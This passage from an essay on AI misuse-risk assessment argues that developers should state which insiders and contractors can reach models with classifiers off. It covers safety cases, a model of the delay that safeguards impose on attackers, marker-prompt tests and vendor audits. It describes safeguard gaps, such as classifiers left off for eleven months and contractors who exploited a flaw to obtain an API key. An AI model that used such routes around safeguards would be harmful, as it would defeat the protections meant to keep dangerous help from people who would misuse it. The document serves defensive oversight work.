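| Expiry | A date, and the changes that force an earlier check | The statement goes out of date and nobody notices |

Logging needs its own field because logging and blocking can fail together, as they did on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A single "safeguards" field would have obscured the logging failure.

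The developer should describe the skill of the most capable person likely to be in the class. Five thousand data workers may know little biology on average, but a vendor may have hired a dozen with doctorates for one project. The developer should also account for accomplices, because a contractor without a laboratory may know someone who has one.

Exclusions need definitions. "We exclude sophisticated insiders" leaves a reader wondering whether that includes engineers at the cloud company that runs the developer's servers.

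Next to each entry, the developer should also write the evidence for it. "Classifier on, according to the design document" and "classifier on, tested from a contractor's account on 3 March" look much the same in a summary, but a design document is not evidence that the classifier was running.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give developers a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before setting out the criteria. They ask developers to describe the threat model behind each test, including the type of attacker, the means of misuse and the AI capabilities that would help, but none of the criteria covers who has access to the model.

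The sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. It describes the attackers well but doesn't specify whether they have a public account or a job at the developer.

The closest criteria require a developer to report which version it tested, which safeguards were on during the test, and whether the testers tried to get past them, but these describe only the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing without safeguards partly because it simulates an attacker who has bypassed them, for instance with a jailbreak. They don't mention people who have such a version because the developer gave it to them. A developer could therefore meet every criterion while thousands of contractors used its model with the filters off.

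STREAM covers only how developers report one kind of test, and it warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The first criterion already covers the attacker's type, and adding the attacker's access would be a small change. It would be worth making because Delaney and colleagues recommend STREAM for reports on internal models too.

The standard does include two requirements that should also apply to access conditions. Developers should state before a test which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and they should say what evidence would overturn their conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least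 partly, but none gave concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions. All three date from spring 2025, so practice may have improved since. For an access condition, the overturning evidence is easy to specify, because a single contractor account with unfiltered access would disprove "no contractor can use the model without the biology classifier".

### The missing claim in safety cases

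A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim depends on smaller claims, each of which someone can challenge separately. A safety case seems a natural place for an access condition, but a developer can still leave the condition out.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. It argues that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000), that the safeguards keep this risk below a limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence that they will stay in place is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that "no actor outside of the developer" is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them, with no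 mention of people inside the developer.

In the example, testing the safeguards also creates some insiders. The developer pays a red team of employees, contractors or outside users, some of whom it hires for their skill at evading safeguards. The system doesn't ban their accounts during the main test. The safety case therefore depends on skilled people with a partial exemption, but it doesn't address what one of them might do with that exemption.

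*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an "inability" case, in which the developer argues that the model can't help much with the harm, from a "control" case, in which the developer argues that its measures prevent the harm. An inability case also covers insiders if the developer tested the model without its safeguards. In a control case, one possible measure is to limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users. That reduces the risk from everyone else, but the developer then needs a separate argument covering the vetted users.

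The arithmetic that Clymer and colleagues use adapts well to insiders. It starts from the chance that an attacker has succeeded after a given number of days with a model that has no safeguards. If she needs *r* answers and asks *Q* questions a day, the questions take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time she spends getting past them, so she takes longer to reach the same chance of success:

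chance with safeguards after (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she needs 200 answers and asks 10 questions a day. With a public account, she would lose 60 days to refusals, blocked conversations and closed accounts, so she would need 80 days in total. With a helpful-only model and no classifier, *E*(*r*) is zero and she would need 20. A contractor who faces refusal training but no classifier might lose 5 days and need 25. In this model, safeguards work by making people give up, and far more people would give up before day 80 than before day 25.

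A developer can measure *E*(*r*) for each access class by giving red-teamers the same list of requests under each class's safeguards. The method is limited because it assumes that users are novices and that the assistant changes only the time they need. Modeling a trained biologist would require a different success curve, and an insider also has to worry about colleagues reading her logs.

The same model can help set the expiry date. Clymer and colleagues simulate the discovery of a jailbreak that works on every request. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, and the developer allows itself one month to respond. Switching off a classifier has much the same effect for everyone on that route, so with those numbers the developer would have two months to notice. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months. The numbers are illustrative, and a skilled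 insider could move faster than the simulated novices, so the expiry date should err on the early side.

### From "malicious users" to a claim that can fail

Northgate is a hypothetical developer with 300 staff and 5,000 contractors who work for outside vendors. Its draft assessment of biological weapons begins, "We assess misuse by malicious users."

This sentence doesn't specify which test to run. Northgate could ask its public model questions about pathogens, have most of them refused and report a low score, or it could test a helpful-only version and report a high one. Both results would be consistent with the sentence, because it doesn't state what help anyone can get.

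A second draft is better: "We assess misuse by people with a science degree who use our public app, with refusal training and the biology classifier on." Northgate now knows to test whether red-teamers can get harmful requests past those safeguards. It can also say in advance what would change its conclusion, such as any red-teamer getting answers to 80% of the requests within two weeks. But this draft covers only customers. When Northgate lists its own people, it finds four access classes.

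| People | Model and safeguards | Test | Result that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 staff | Pre-release model, refusal training and classifier on | The public safeguard test, repeated through the internal tools | Red-teamers get answers to 80% of requests within two weeks |
| 40 staff | Helpful-only version, classifier off | An uplift trial with trained biologists, compared with the filtered public model | The helpful-only group completes on average two more of ten critical steps |
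| 4,800 contractors | Released model, refusal training and classifier on | The public safeguard test, from contractors' accounts | The safeguards stop fewer requests than they do for the public |
| 200 contractors | Released model, refusal training on, classifier off | The safeguard test without the classifier, using red-teamers trained in biology | Red-teamers get answers to 80% of requests within two weeks |

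The thresholds are invented, and Northgate would have to defend its own. It could then write this entry for the 200 contractors:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, up to 200 contractors from two vendors can hold open-ended conversations with release 4.1 on our feedback platform. Each contractor has access for at most three months and can't fine-tune the model or copy its weights. The model has refusal training. The biology classifier flags conversations but doesn't block them. We log every conversation, and a reviewer from outside the project reads all the flagged ones within seven days. The vendors check each contractor's identity, qualifications and two references against our written standard, and we audit the vendors each quarter. We assume an attacker with a doctorate in microbiology and one accomplice who has a laboratory. We exclude agents of foreign intelligence services because we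 can't reliably detect them, so our rating doesn't include the risk they pose. This statement expires on 30 June 2027, or sooner if we change the model, the classifier settings or a vendor.

An assessor could check almost any sentence in the entry. Finding more than 200 contractors, a flagged conversation that waited a month for review, or a vendor that never called a reference would show that a specific claim is wrong. Northgate can also use the entry to decide whom to recruit for its tests. If the assumed attacker has a doctorate, undergraduates would be the wrong participants.

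A test's format can determine whether it shows a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, when the models had to pick one correct answer from a list. As Reed and colleagues point out, the test's designers later used a harder format, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. If o3 had been Northgate's internal model and o1 its public one, the easier format would have suggested that insiders gained nothing from their access.

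Northgate also shouldn't assume that its helpful-only version is its most capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because helpful-only training had damaged the model. The safest course is to test the exact version each class uses.

An entry that reports a null result should state how large an effect the trial could have detected. If Northgate's trial had only a dozen biologists, for example, it could easily miss a difference of two steps.

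### Where to put insiders in the assessment

Northgate can assess its insiders in the main threat model, write a separate one for them, or exclude them and admit it.

The main threat model suits the 260 staff and 4,800 contractors who have the same kinds of safeguards as the public. One rating then covers both them and the customers, and nobody is left out of both documents. It works badly for the 240 people without a classifier, who would barely change an average across millions of customers even if they posed much of the risk.

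A separate threat model is better for those 240, since the evidence about them largely concerns vetting, logs and contracts. Separation also makes it easier to keep a few details confidential. Delaney and colleagues want separate arguments for insiders and for models that misbehave on their own, and the same reasoning supports separating insiders from customers. But somebody has to add the results together. If Northgate put the yearly risk from customers at 1 in 10,000 and the risk from insiders at 1 in 10,000, it might call each "very low", although the total would be about 1 in 5,000. Northgate should give the total in its headline rating or state plainly that the rating leaves it out.

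Open exclusion takes the least work and is sometimes enough. If tests show that a model without safeguards gives nobody meaningful help, a developer can say so in a sentence and leave out the rest. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5 as a good example of an explained omission. METR skipped certain sabotage tests and explained that the model wasn't good enough at acting on its own to make them necessary.

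Stating an exclusion, even with a poor justification, is better than not mentioning it, because readers then know what the rating leaves out and a regulator knows what to ask about. Employees can also correct a written justification. An engineer who reads "we exclude contractors because they use the same filters as the public" may know that this is false and report it.

Excluding insiders from a misuse risk rating is not enough when they may pose as much risk as everyone else. If public safeguards are strong and thousands of insiders have unfiltered access, the rating could cover the smaller part of the risk. The exclusion also helps little if it appears in an appendix while the summary reads "misuse risk is very low".

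It can also fail because no other document covers the excluded people. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) openly excluded intentional misuse by people, as did the later *Sabotage Risk Report*. The company assessed misuse in February 2026 but left out the feedback platforms. Someone who read that assessment alongside either report could have believed that together they covered everybody.

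Northgate should therefore give the approximate size of any group it excludes. It should also name the document that assesses those people, or say that there isn't one.

### Marker prompts

The quickest way to test the statement is to send a marker prompt, a harmless message that the developer has set its classifier to treat as dangerous. Antivirus makers have long used a similar test with the EICAR test file, which is harmless but which their programs treat as a virus.

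Northgate would send the marker by every route in its access condition, including each vendor's login and each internal tool. For the 260 staff and 4,800 contractors, the classifier should block and log it. For the 40 staff and 200 contractors without blocking, the model may answer, but the log should still record a flag. Northgate should then follow a few markers through to the reviewer, because an alert that nobody reads does very little good. Once automated, the test takes almost no effort to run every day.

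The test has blind spots:

- It covers only the routes that somebody has listed.
- A special test account may have different settings from a real contractor's, so Northgate should send some markers from ordinary accounts, or from new accounts that it sets up in the same way.
- A marker proves that the classifier is connected, but not that it recognises real danger. Northgate needs some realistic requests as well, written by people who know which questions are safe to use.
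- Someone who has copied the weights to her own computer never touches the routes at all.

### Comparing the access list with live accounts

Northgate can find unlisted routes by repeating each month the search for unfiltered accounts that produced its access list. If the search finds a working account with no matching name on the list, Northgate needs to explain it the same day. Listed names without working accounts are usually harmless.

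A still simpler test, which needs no names, is to compare the number of conversations on each route with the number of classifier verdicts. If the classifier records a verdict on every conversation, the two numbers should match. A route with a million conversations and no verdicts has no working classifier, even if its settings show one as enabled.

This check is weaker against borrowed or stolen access. The Next Web reports that the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in spring 2026 had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. To catch someone using a listed person's key, Northgate would have to notice that the requests came from an unfamiliar network, or that a contractor on a writing project was using a cybersecurity model. The check also misses people who could switch off a classifier but haven't yet.

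### Auditing vendors' vetting

To test the vetting field, Northgate picks contractors at random, asks the vendor for their files and repeats some of the checks. Northgate should choose the names itself, since the vendor would send its best files. With the vendor's agreement, it could also have a tester apply for a job with an invented degree to see whether anyone notices.

The sample size limits what an audit can find. If a vendor skipped the reference check for 1 contractor in 10, a random sample of 30 files would include at least one such case about 96% of the time. If it skipped the check for 1 in 100, the same sample would include no such cases about 74% of the time. An audit of 30 files is therefore likely to catch a vendor that often skips checks, but not a single corrupt recruiter who skips them for a few contractors.

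The audit tests whether the vendor met the access condition. It doesn't prove that the contractors are safe, even if their files are perfect, because an attacker with a real degree and good references can pass without falsifying anything. Other checks have to address the risk from people who pass.

Outside testers need a similar audit. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, but someone still has to check that the organisations comply. Anthropic introduced the practices after models caused incidents in outside test environments, so they may do little about a malicious tester.

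### Reading transcripts from staff as well as contractors

Reading conversations is the only one of these checks that looks directly for misuse. Northgate should read every flagged conversation from its insiders if there are few enough, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones in case the flagging fails. It should hide the writers' names and employers from reviewers at first, because a reviewer may excuse a question from a colleague that would alarm her coming from a contractor. Most of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search of its feedback platforms came from its own teams, so a review limited to contractors would have missed them.

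Northgate can also measure how much its reviewers miss. A colleague writes 20 conversations that imitate misuse, and Northgate mixes them in with the real ones. If the reviewers find 14, they probably miss roughly a third of similar conversations, though 20 examples give only a rough estimate. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report the same figures for AI programs that monitor other models, namely how much known bad behaviour they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

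Reviewers can read only what was recorded. They should sometimes read everything one person wrote over several months, in case that person has spread a plan over many conversations. Even then, a malicious red-teamer's questions may look like ordinary work.

### What would have exposed Anthropic's gap

Filling in the head-count field would probably have led Anthropic to put the feedback platforms on the list, since someone would have had to write down 50,000 people and the vendors that vetted them. The safeguards field might not have helped, because the setting that disabled the classifiers was meant only for internal use, and an honest employee could easily have written "classifier on" for the platforms. A marker prompt from any contractor's account would then have shown that this was wrong.

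Comparing totals might have worked without the form. Anthropic had raw transcripts from the platforms but no record of flagged traffic. If its classifiers normally record a verdict on harmless messages too, a count would have revealed the gap within days, even if nobody had thought of the platforms as a risk.

The other checks would have found less. A vendor audit would have found the weak vetting but not the missing classifiers. A small random sample of transcripts would probably have found nothing, because reviewers later flagged only about one transcript per 110,000 exchanges.

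A model could have searched Northgate's code for the setting. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". That review covered misalignment, but Northgate could ask a model to find every setting in its code that turns off a classifier and list the routes that use each one. The reviewer would be one of the developer's own models, a conflict of interest that Claude acknowledged at the start of its review. An engineer would have to confirm what the model found, and Northgate would still need the marker prompts, since a setting can look correct in the code and fail on the server.

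If any of these checks fails, Northgate should withdraw the rating that relied on the false statement until it has redone the analysis, even if it finds no misuse. Delaney and colleagues likewise say that a serious and unforeseen security incident should prompt a new safety case. Before it signs the next statement, Northgate should also find out what else the same setting, vendor or key controlled.
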